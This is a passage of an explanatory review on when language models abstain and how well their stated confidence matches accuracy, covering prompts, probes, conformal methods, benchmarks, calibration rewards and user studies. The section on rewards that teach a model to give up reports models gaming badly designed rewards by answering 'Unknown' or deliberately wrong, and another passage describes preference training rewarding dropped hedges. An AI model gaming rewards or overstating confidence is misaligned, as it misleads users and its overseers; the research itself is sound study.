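One possible explanation is that the models don't know how likely they are to be right, so Moon gave them the probability. He showed each model one of its own answers, told it the answer had, for example, a 70% chance of being correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain under the rule. The models still barely responded to the threshold.

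Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" also undid its caution, raising the share of questions it answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to more than 90%. A version trained at four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose, but the same line undid its caution too.

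The models in Moon's study are far smaller than frontier systems, and the four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested mostly abstained more as the threshold rose. Two of the larger open models in Moon's study could apply a probability when he supplied it, but this ability hardly affected their decisions about their own answers. If an evaluation reports only how often a model abstains, readers can therefore mistake a response to the wording for a response to the stakes.

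Zong and colleagues tried a fuller prompt, called I-CALM. They asked the model to state its confidence, told it the payoff for each outcome, and added principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it guess anyway to see whether its answer would have been right. For OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the table compares I-CALM with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

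| Prompt, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Declined although the guess was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain "I don't know" instruction | 23 | 6 | 71 | 26 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 | 9 |

Zong and colleagues treat the plain instruction as excessively cautious. It clearly was for Llama 3 8B, which answered only 0.2% of questions under it. For GPT-5 mini, the answer depends on how heavily errors count, because I-CALM added about 14 right answers and about 14 wrong ones. Under the payoffs in the I-CALM prompt, the plain instruction scores about 45 points per 100 questions and I-CALM about 34, while declining every question would score 40.

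GPT-5 mini didn't follow the payoffs closely. If p is the probability of being right, answering has an expected value of p − (1 − p), which exceeds the 0.4 for abstaining only when p is above 70%. But only 65% of the model's answers were right. A simple cut-off on its stated confidence did slightly better than I-CALM at the same coverage, with 32% of answers wrong instead of 36%. I-CALM did better on the other two models, so its average score for choosing which questions to answer was 28.7% higher than that of the best alternative.

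### Moving the decision outside the model

Developers can also train a model to abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what such training achieves by comparing methods at equal coverage, meaning that each method answers the same share of questions. The paper illustrates why this matters with one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but the second gives far more right answers. These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was surest of.

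At equal coverage, a method can lower the error rate only by giving better answers or by choosing better which answers to withhold. The researchers separate the two by tracking each question:

remaining errors = original errors − (errors corrected − right answers spoiled) − errors withheld

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Training corrects 8 of these and makes 3 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 5. The trained model declines to answer 20 other questions, 16 of which the original model got wrong. That leaves 40 − 5 − 16 = 19 errors among 80 answers.

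Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a training method that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. A threshold on the original model's semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between its repeated answers, did just as well, at 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with a net gain of about five right answers for every 100 questions it answered.

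The researchers therefore train a model only for accuracy, then add a probe that estimates whether each answer is right and withhold answers that score below a threshold. When the methods answered the same share of questions, this one's error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other training methods. The advantage over TruthRL is slight, since the method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. A clearer benefit is control over how often the model answers. The same model can serve a quiz app and a pharmacy with different thresholds, whereas TruthRL answered about as often as before even when the researchers retrained it with a different reward for abstaining.

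These results support the argument from ability, since accuracy training lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons. But the training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, and the researchers had to refit the probe to compensate. A more able model therefore still needs a good confidence signal. The evidence covers only factual questions and three open models.

### Conformal abstention

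Conformal abstention sets the threshold for abstaining with held-out questions, which the developer has answers to but did not use in training, and uses statistical theory to guarantee a property of later answers. It is related to Geifman and El-Yaniv's method for image classifiers. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a closely related method that bounds the error rate among the answers a system gives.

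The developer first chooses a maximum error rate, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, such as 5%. The model answers the held-out questions, and each answer gets an uncertainty score and a mark of right or wrong. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts the n answers it would release and the share of them that are wrong. That share could be low by luck, so the method adds a safety margin:

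upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(1/γ) ÷ 2n)

Here γ is the chance that this particular bound is too low. Splitting the 5% equally among three candidate thresholds gives a γ of about 1.67%. Suppose there are 2,000 held-out questions.

| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 9.4% |
| Middle | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 9.5% |
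| Loose | 1,500 | 135 | 9.0% | 12.7% |

The developer picks the middle threshold, which releases the most answers while keeping the bound below 10%. The loose threshold also had an observed error rate below 10%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above that. If no threshold passes, the method reports that the target can't be met. Dong and Shinnou also offer a more exact bound with a smaller margin. Their proof requires the developer to fix the candidate thresholds beforehand and split the 5% among them. Their published algorithm does neither, so the proof doesn't cover it as written.

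*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two guarantees, one on how often the model answers and one on how often those answers are right. The second follows from Bayes' rule. If a model is right on 60% of questions, releases answers to 50%, and releases three quarters of its right answers, then 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 0.50 = 90% of the released answers are right. The guarantee therefore depends on the model's accuracy as well as the signal used to choose which answers to release. Across six datasets, the answers the method released were right 75% of the time on average, which would be far too low for drug doses.

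Both methods assume exchangeability, which means that held-out and later questions come from the same source, so their order carries no information. Suppose that half of the 2,000 held-out questions were about familiar subjects and half about obscure ones. The middle threshold released 900 familiar answers, 18 of them wrong, and 100 obscure answers, 32 of them wrong. If nine in ten later questions are about obscure subjects, the same model and threshold release about 90 familiar and 90 obscure answers per 1,000 questions. About 31 of those 180 answers are wrong, an error rate of 17%.

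A guarantee based on footage of dry roads would not hold in the rain, and Moon saw this kind of failure in practice. He fitted the probabilities behind his external threshold on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied them to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. With a 75% threshold, the system scored worse than one that declined every question. When he fitted the probabilities on PopQA and applied them to TriviaQA, the system was too cautious.

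Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate across all released answers. In the example, that rate was 5%, but a third of the obscure answers were wrong.

### Error and abstention rates in 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, gives current figures for how frontier AI models answer factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The paper on the first version, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that this score reflects a model's usefulness better than scoring that rewards guesses.

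The benchmark's published scores imply roughly the following results for two leading models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or answered in part | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the list, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the net score because it declines far more often. For every 100 questions, Fable gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini and 17 more wrong ones. Fable is therefore the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one.

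The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model did not get right. Fable's rate is about 69%, even though only 22% of all its responses are wrong. The Decoder reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5 in 2026 and attributed it to the model's tendency to answer when unsure. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the current list, at 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, which means it declined or only partly answered about half of the questions. In September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' rankings was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that ranked far from the top on accuracy.

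Newer models do not always abstain more. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, working without web search, answered 60.1% of Anthropic's own set of hard questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, according to the summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. That leaves 27% wrong.

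Net scores have nonetheless risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13 (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a harder set of questions, after Artificial Analysis removed those that most models could answer. It got 59% right and 5% wrong, so its score would stay above zero even if each error subtracted nine points, while Fable's would fall far below.

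## Whether training can make stated confidence match accuracy, including on new tasks

A net score counts right and wrong answers but ignores the model's stated confidence. A chatbot that gives a birthday and adds that it is 30% sure has answered without misleading the user, who has a reason to check. But the number helps only if it is well calibrated. Researchers have found rewards that teach models to state calibrated confidence on the kinds of questions used in training, but it is less certain that the skill carries over to other kinds.

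### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, lists calibration as part of honesty. Claude should acknowledge relevant uncertainty or ignorance and avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has", even when the evidence points away from an official scientific or government position. The constitution also treats deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty, and it lists needless caveats among Claude's possible faults, so a model that hedged everything would also fall short.

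OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in the February 2025 version and "Do not lie" as a user-level rule, which has stronger status. Under the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), customisation can override guidelines but not higher-level principles. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a revision on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

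These documents describe a goal rather than the models' current behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems. The usual training rewards don't favour honest statements of confidence, so a developer needs a reward that does to get closer to this goal.

### How post-training can damage calibration

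Pretraining gives a model some incentive to get its probabilities right, but post-training introduces other rewards, which may have nothing to do with calibration.

Training on human preferences can make a chatbot sound more confident without making it more accurate. Developers train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two replies people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A rater who can't check an obscure birthday has to judge the reply by how it reads, and readers in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues trusted long explanations and the words "I am sure". Suppose raters see two replies with the same wrong date, one hedged and one not, and prefer the unhedged one 60% of the time. The reward model will learn to score unhedged replies higher, and the chatbot can then raise its reward by dropping its hedges.

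Reasoning models often learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely, with a reward of 1 if a program finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that such a reward encourages guessing, as does a benchmark that counts only right answers.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave an early public example of post-training making a model's confidence match its accuracy less closely. But post-training does not necessarily worsen every measure of confidence. Damani and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues (2023), who studied models post-trained on human feedback and found that the confidence these models stated was better calibrated than their output probabilities.

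The choice of training method also matters. *Know When You're Wrong* reports training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three ways on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, gave an expected calibration error of 3.4 points and an AUROC of 0.88. Reinforcement learning gave 13.5 points and 0.81. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, gave an AUROC of 0.79. Qwen3-4B had been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so fine-tuning could undo much of the harm from that earlier training. However, the training data included self-evaluation exercises, which gave the model direct practice at the skill.

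Reinforcement learning did slightly reduce the calibration error in that experiment, but only because the model became more accurate. If a model is 90% confident in everything and its accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 15, even though its confidence is no more informative than before.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that the training method also affects where in a model's reasoning its confidence is informative. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems. The first imitated correct solutions by a stronger model. The second learned by reinforcement, based on whether its final answers were right. The third wrote its own solutions while the stronger model supplied a target for each token, a method called on-policy distillation.

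The researchers measured confidence by how sharply a model's probabilities concentrated on a single next token. They had each version solve a problem many times and took the most common answer, first among all its solutions and then among only the most confident 10%. Using only the most confident solutions raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the version trained by reinforcement, but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% for the imitating version and from 58.5% to 53.5% for the distilled one. In the later part of its reasoning, the distilled model was on average more confident when its solution was wrong than when it was right.

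The method that did worse in the Qwen3-4B experiment gave the best signal here for choosing among finished solutions. The results are compatible because Li and colleagues' measure isn't a probability. It can rank solutions but can't be too high or too low, and it may differ from the confidence a model would state. The study also covers only one small model and maths.

### Why the Brier penalty rewards honesty

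A developer can instead make confidence part of the reward. The model gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model loses

(q − outcome)²

This is the Brier penalty, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. If the model's answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

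Multiplying this out gives q² − 2pq + p, which is the same as

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the stated confidence q. The first is zero when q equals the true probability p and positive otherwise, so the expected penalty is smallest when the two are equal. The figures below are for a model that is right 70% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
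|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A model's answer is either right or wrong, so a 70% chance of being right means that the model answers 70% of questions correctly among those that look equally doubtful given what it has learned. Training on many such questions pushes the model's stated confidence towards 70%, even if it starts out higher or lower.

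The penalty has a serious flaw if a developer uses it alone, because a model can avoid it by giving useless answers. A model that is right 30% of the time and honestly states 30% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It could reduce this to zero, and be perfectly calibrated, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong, such as a birthday of 31 February, and stating 0% confidence.

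Damani and colleagues therefore add 1 point for a right answer. An honest model's expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected reward is 0.49 when p is 70%, 0.09 when p is 30%, and zero for the deliberately wrong answer. Because the reward rises with p, the model always does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. The proof also covers other penalties that are smallest for honest forecasts, if they have an upper limit and the points for a right answer are large enough.

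A logarithmic penalty has no such limit. The penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. At a 30% chance of being right, the honest model's expected penalty is 0.61, more than the 0.3 points it expects for correctness, so it would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose.

### What the reward achieved in training

Damani and colleagues tried their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model straight from pretraining. They had it write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and then a confidence between 0 and 1. For comparison, they trained the same model on correctness alone and asked it for its confidence afterwards. They also trained a separate model of the same size to judge the correctness-trained model's answers.

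One experiment used questions from HotpotQA, which typically require facts from two different paragraphs. The model received eight paragraphs per question. Both relevant paragraphs were present for a third of the 20,000 training questions, one was missing for another third, and both were missing for the rest. The text therefore could not support an answer to many of the questions, and training rewarded low confidence on those. The table gives the results on new HotpotQA questions.

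| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, confidence from a separate model | 63.0% | 7 points | 0.66 |
| Correctness reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 |

The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. The correctness reward produced a model with a calibration error of 37 points and an AUROC of 0.50, which is what a model would score if it stated 100% confidence in every answer and was right 63% of the time. The model had apparently stopped stating lower confidence levels. Its calibration error was still smaller than before training, because it answered more questions correctly. The comparison between the two rewards is also somewhat unfair, since this model had never been trained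 to state its confidence.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 37 to 34 points. When they told the model trained with the Brier penalty to skip the analysis, its error rose from 3 to 9 points and its replies shrank from 249 tokens to 113. A developer could therefore keep most of the benefit with shorter replies.

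The results were less impressive in another experiment, which used 15,000 maths problems. The Brier penalty cut the calibration error from 26 points to 10 without reducing accuracy. The separate model also reached 10 points, but it was clearly better at picking out wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for the Brier-trained model's stated confidence. Even on HotpotQA, the output probabilities of the correctness-trained model had a slightly higher AUROC than the Brier-trained model's stated confidence (0.72 compared with 0.69), although their calibration error was 36 points.

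The Brier penalty is quadratic, which may help explain why calibration improves more easily than discrimination. Suppose a model is right on 60% of one group of questions and 80% of another group of the same size. If it states 70% for all of them, it is perfectly calibrated overall, and failing to distinguish the groups adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to its expected penalty. Learning to tell the groups apart might take a lot of training for such a small gain.

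Damani and colleagues also tried training the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis, written by DeepSeek-R1, before the reinforcement learning. This raised its AUROC on maths to 0.78, level with the separate model. But its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples. The researchers suspect that the extra training made it forget some of what it knew.

### Rewards that teach a model to give up

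Damani and colleagues (2025) predicted that a badly designed reward could encourage deliberate errors. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that this can happen on ordinary question sets. They compared rewards on three small models, using maths problems and questions about supplied texts. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training with six of the rewards. HotpotQA-Modified is HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

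| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness with Brier penalty | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Correctness with double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
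| Averaged threshold score | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 31.7% |

With the Brier penalty alone, the model stopped giving right answers altogether. With the correctness points added, it was about as accurate as a model trained on correctness alone. But doubling the penalty was enough to cause harm. An honest model then expects

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

which is negative whenever p is below 50%. For any such question, the model earns more by giving up, and some of its replies were indeed "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On HotpotQA-Modified its accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones.

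Replying "Unknown" when the chance of being right is below 50% isn't necessarily bad, since the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose rewards the same behaviour when a wrong answer loses 1 point. But a developer might introduce this threshold by accident, and the model also applied it badly. On DeepMath it replied "Unknown" to every problem, including easy ones that it could have solved more than half the time, while on BigMath it kept trying hard problems that it should have skipped to maximise its reward. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when a model learns to exploit such a reward.

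The averaged threshold score in the last row comes from the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks, in which a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) at a threshold of t. Suppose a model states a confidence c, and the system gives its answer whenever c is at least t. Averaging the score over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives

c for a right answer, and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.9 points and a wrong one loses 1.4. At 99%, a right answer earns only 0.09 points more, but a wrong one loses 3.6. Wu and colleagues grade models with the same formula, which they call the Behavioral Alignment Score, because it reflects how much harm a very confident error can do.

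Stating the true probability also gives the highest expected value of this score, but overconfidence lowers it more than underconfidence does. If the true probability is 70%, stating 90% lowers the expected score by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Under the Brier penalty, both lower it by 0.04. Tan and colleagues ranked eight rewards by how much they penalise overconfidence, and the trained models' biases mostly followed that order. Models trained only on correctness were the most overconfident. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many replies had an invalid format.

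A developer of a tool for drug doses could therefore choose a reward that favours underconfidence over overconfidence. This may lower accuracy, since the averaged threshold score reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%. The score's formula creates no incentive for wrong answers, so the drop must have another cause, such as less stable training.

### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

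A model trained with the Brier penalty might learn to notice when an answer is doubtful, which would help on any subject. It might also learn its typical success rates on the kinds of question it was trained on, such as about 60%, which would be useless on other kinds. To test whether what their models learned carried over, Damani and colleagues gave them questions unlike those used in training. The model trained on HotpotQA, for example, received trivia, maths, common-sense and graduate-level science questions.

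| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy on new tasks | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness with Brier penalty | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Maths | Correctness | 52.5% | 49 points | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Maths | Correctness with Brier penalty | 50.9% | 25 points | 0.60 | 0.28 |
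| Maths, after 500 example analyses | Correctness with Brier penalty | 43.8% | 18 points | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The HotpotQA results contain the best evidence for a general ability. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the new tasks, so it separated doubtful answers from sound ones about equally well on both. Merely learning to state lower numbers would not have produced this result. But its calibration error rose from 3 points on HotpotQA to 21 on the new tasks. Its stated confidence apparently still reflected which answers were more doubtful, but was a much poorer guide to how often they were right.

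If that is what happened, a developer could correct the stated confidence using some labelled questions from the new subject, much as temperature scaling does for a classifier. Wu and colleagues tested one such correction, isotonic regression, which learns from labelled examples how to adjust each stated confidence and never reverses their order. They report that it made models' confidence more useful for deciding when to answer. They also got better confidence estimates, without training, by asking a model for several candidate answers with a probability for each. Neither method helps with questions from a subject that nobody has sampled.

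On new tasks, the model trained on maths stated its confidence less accurately than the one trained on HotpotQA, with a Brier penalty of 0.28 compared with 0.21. It also did worse than a system that stated 50% for every answer, which would have a penalty of 0.25 whatever its accuracy, because it would always be 0.5 away from the outcome. The maths-trained model's stated confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones somewhat, with an AUROC of 0.60.

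The choice of training questions may account for part of the difference. HotpotQA with missing paragraphs gave the model practice with several sources of doubt, including texts that didn't contain the answer, while maths problems have all the information in the question. Damani and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they also used different prompts for the two sets.

A model can also state too much total confidence across contradictory answers. If it gives three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts and states 60% confidence in each, its probabilities add up to 180%, though at most one date can be right. On HotpotQA, the totals for the model trained with the Brier penalty were close to 100%. On new tasks they were often higher, but still much closer to 100% than those of the correctness-trained model.

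Wu and colleagues' April 2026 benchmark compares stated confidence across subjects for twelve models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok-3, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b, but none from the GPT-5, Claude or Gemini families. The models' calibration errors ranged from 49.0 to 84.2 points on SimpleQA's short factual questions, but the large models' errors were near zero on MedQA's medical questions.

The models could produce this contrast simply by stating high confidence on every question, even if they know their limits no better in medicine than in trivia. GPT-4o stated an average confidence of about 90% but answered only about a fifth of the SimpleQA questions correctly. A model that always states 90% will appear well calibrated on any test where it is right nine times out of ten, and very overconfident on SimpleQA. The near-zero calibration errors on MedQA are therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge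 in medicine, unless the models also state higher confidence when they are right than when they are wrong.

GPT-4o solved 11.7% of the problems from AIME, an American maths contest, and had a Behavioral Alignment Score of −5.06. A model that declined every problem would score zero. A smaller Mistral model solved fewer problems than GPT-4o but scored higher because its errors were less confident. A model from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss family solved 75.0% and scored 0.57.

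Cencerrado and colleagues' probes and Moon's fitted probabilities also failed on some new kinds of question. These failures and the HotpotQA results suggest that models can learn to identify doubtful answers in a way that partly carries over to new subjects, but that they mostly have to learn the exact percentages for each subject.

The Brier penalty would do little to help the driving system trained without rain. If the system is right 99% of the time on dry roads when it judges its current speed to be safe, the penalty will train it to state 99% confidence, and no training example would train it to state less on a wet road. Training on HotpotQA worked because the researchers had put failures into the data.

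### Forecasting success before the attempt

Damani and colleagues had their models answer first and then state their confidence. For a task that takes hours, a user would want to know the chance of success beforehand, so they can choose another system, break the task up or do it themselves. Estimating that chance beforehand is harder for the model because it can't yet examine its own work.

Li and colleagues measured something close to such a forecast. They tested how well the sharpness of the model's probabilities, just before it wrote the first token of a solution, predicted whether its most common answer would be right. The average AUROC over four sets of maths problems was 0.64 for the distilled version, 0.59 for the original model and 0.53 for the version that imitated solutions. All three are poor, and well below the 0.86 that Kadavath and colleagues reached on trivia by training a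 model to predict its own success.

The version trained with reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.32, which is below chance, because it tended to start out more confident on problems it would fail. Li and colleagues conclude that it was poor at judging difficulty, but its confidence was still informative, since reversing the order would give an AUROC of 0.68, the highest of the four. A developer would need labelled problems to discover that the order has to be reversed, and couldn't assume the same for other kinds of problem.

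The same model's confidence became informative once it had settled on an approach, which suggests that a system could usefully revise its forecast as it works. Li and colleagues tried a related idea, abandoning a solution as soon as its confidence fell below a threshold. With the version that imitated solutions, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 18.8% to 26.9% when they cut tokens to 30% of the full amount. For the other two versions, the best part of the solution to rely on was different, and the researchers defined it as a share of the solution's final length, which a system can't know while it is still writing.

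A long task also magnifies small errors in confidence. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions, has to complete 20 steps and has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If any mistake ruins the result and the steps are independent, it succeeds with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

If an agent believes that its chance of success at each of 20 steps is 98%, it will forecast a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of completing the task. If its true chance at each step is 95%, its chance of completing the task is about 36%, so an overestimate of 3 points per step becomes one of 31 points for the whole task. Real tasks can differ from this calculation in either direction, because an agent that runs tests may find and repair a mistake, while an early misunderstanding can make all the later steps wrong.

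Stating 98% confidence in a step when the true probability is 95% adds only 0.03², or 0.0009, to the expected Brier penalty. The averaged threshold score adds about 0.016 for the same mistake, roughly 17 times as much, because it penalizes errors near certainty much more heavily. Alternatively, a developer could have the agent forecast the success of the whole task and apply the Brier penalty to that forecast. The same overconfidence would then add about 0.09, but this training would require many completed tasks with known outcomes, which are far more expensive to collect than answers to 20,000 short questions.

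An agent could also report its doubts during the task and ask for help, but Anthropic's constitution lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the behaviours that make Claude less useful. To decide when a check is necessary, the agent needs a reasonable estimate of its chance of going wrong at that point, so a rule about asking for help depends on the same calibration as the forecast.

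## Whether people make use of stated uncertainty

Even perfectly calibrated confidence helps users only if they notice it, understand it and act on it. Every proposal to display confidence assumes that they will. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers responded to stated doubt. Other researchers have shown people labels, percentages, hedges, highlights and refusals, and measured the effects.

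### Less trust and better-placed trust

A warning can lower people's trust in a system without helping them. A warning helps if people stop following the wrong answers and keep following the right ones. Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an assistant that is right on 50 of them. Each question has only two possible answers, so a person who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. The table compares two imaginary warnings.

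| Warning | Right answers followed (of 50) | Wrong answers followed (of 50) | Questions the person gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 35 | 60 |
| Equal doubt about all answers | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| More doubt about wrong answers | 43 | 17 | 76 |

Both warnings reduce the number of answers the person follows from 80 to 60. With the warning that casts equal doubt on every answer, the person stops following ten right answers and ten wrong ones, so their score stays at 60. The other warning raises the score to 76. The two warnings would look equally effective in a study that reported only the fall in reliance.

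Warnings that make people doubt right and wrong answers equally do harm when the assistant is usually right. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a warning lowers the share of answers people follow by 20 percentage points for right and wrong answers alike. People then lose 16 right answers and avoid only 4 wrong ones. Researchers often test warnings with an assistant that is right half the time, which makes indiscriminate warnings look better than they would with an accurate assistant.

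### Labels, percentages and sources

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, combined eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151. All participants were in the United States and already used AI. In the experiment, each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day. The screenshots came in six formats.

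| Format | What participants saw with the answer |
|---|---|
| Label | High or low confidence, in words, with a "Learn more" link |
| Bubble | The same words in a more prominent chat bubble |
| Percentage | 85% or 30% |
| Sources | Icons for the sources |
| Sources and wording | Icons, with a phrase about experts agreeing or a suggestion to double-check |
| No indicator | Nothing |

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Across the four formats that expressed confidence, the average rating was 3.77 when the stated confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low, a very small difference. No format made people respond significantly more strongly to whether confidence was high or low. Labels led to slightly more trust than percentages, but showing an indicator often had no effect compared with showing none.

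The researchers displayed both high and low confidence with right answers and with wrong ones, so the display could not help participants tell them apart. The experiment therefore measured how strongly people react to displayed confidence, not how much accurate confidence would help them. Participants already rated right answers about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones. If they had reacted the same way to a perfectly accurate display, that gap would have grown to about 0.3 points, which is still small.

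The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust. This is unsurprising, because people who know whether an answer is right don't need an estimate of how likely it is to be right. The indicators could still be useful beforehand, when a user has to decide whether to trust the answer.

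Trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence display and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one, averaged over right and wrong answers. High confidence had raised people's trust to begin with, which may explain part of the difference. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious displays may be preferable, but a display that understates confidence also discourages people from using right answers.

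Participants trusted the medical answers least, whichever indicator they saw. The paper describes confidence indicators as less effective for medical questions, but its analysis of perceived accuracy found no significant interaction between confidence and topic. The effects may be small partly because people judged a single screenshot and had no decision to make.

### What people think "confidence" means

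Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

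People act differently depending on how they interpret "85% confident", so even a perfectly calibrated figure could mislead those who don't read it as a probability. Someone who does read it that way expects about one answer in seven to be wrong, and may look up anything important. Someone who thinks it means that 85% of the text is accurate might look for the faulty sentence, and someone who thinks the system has already checked the answer may not check it at all.

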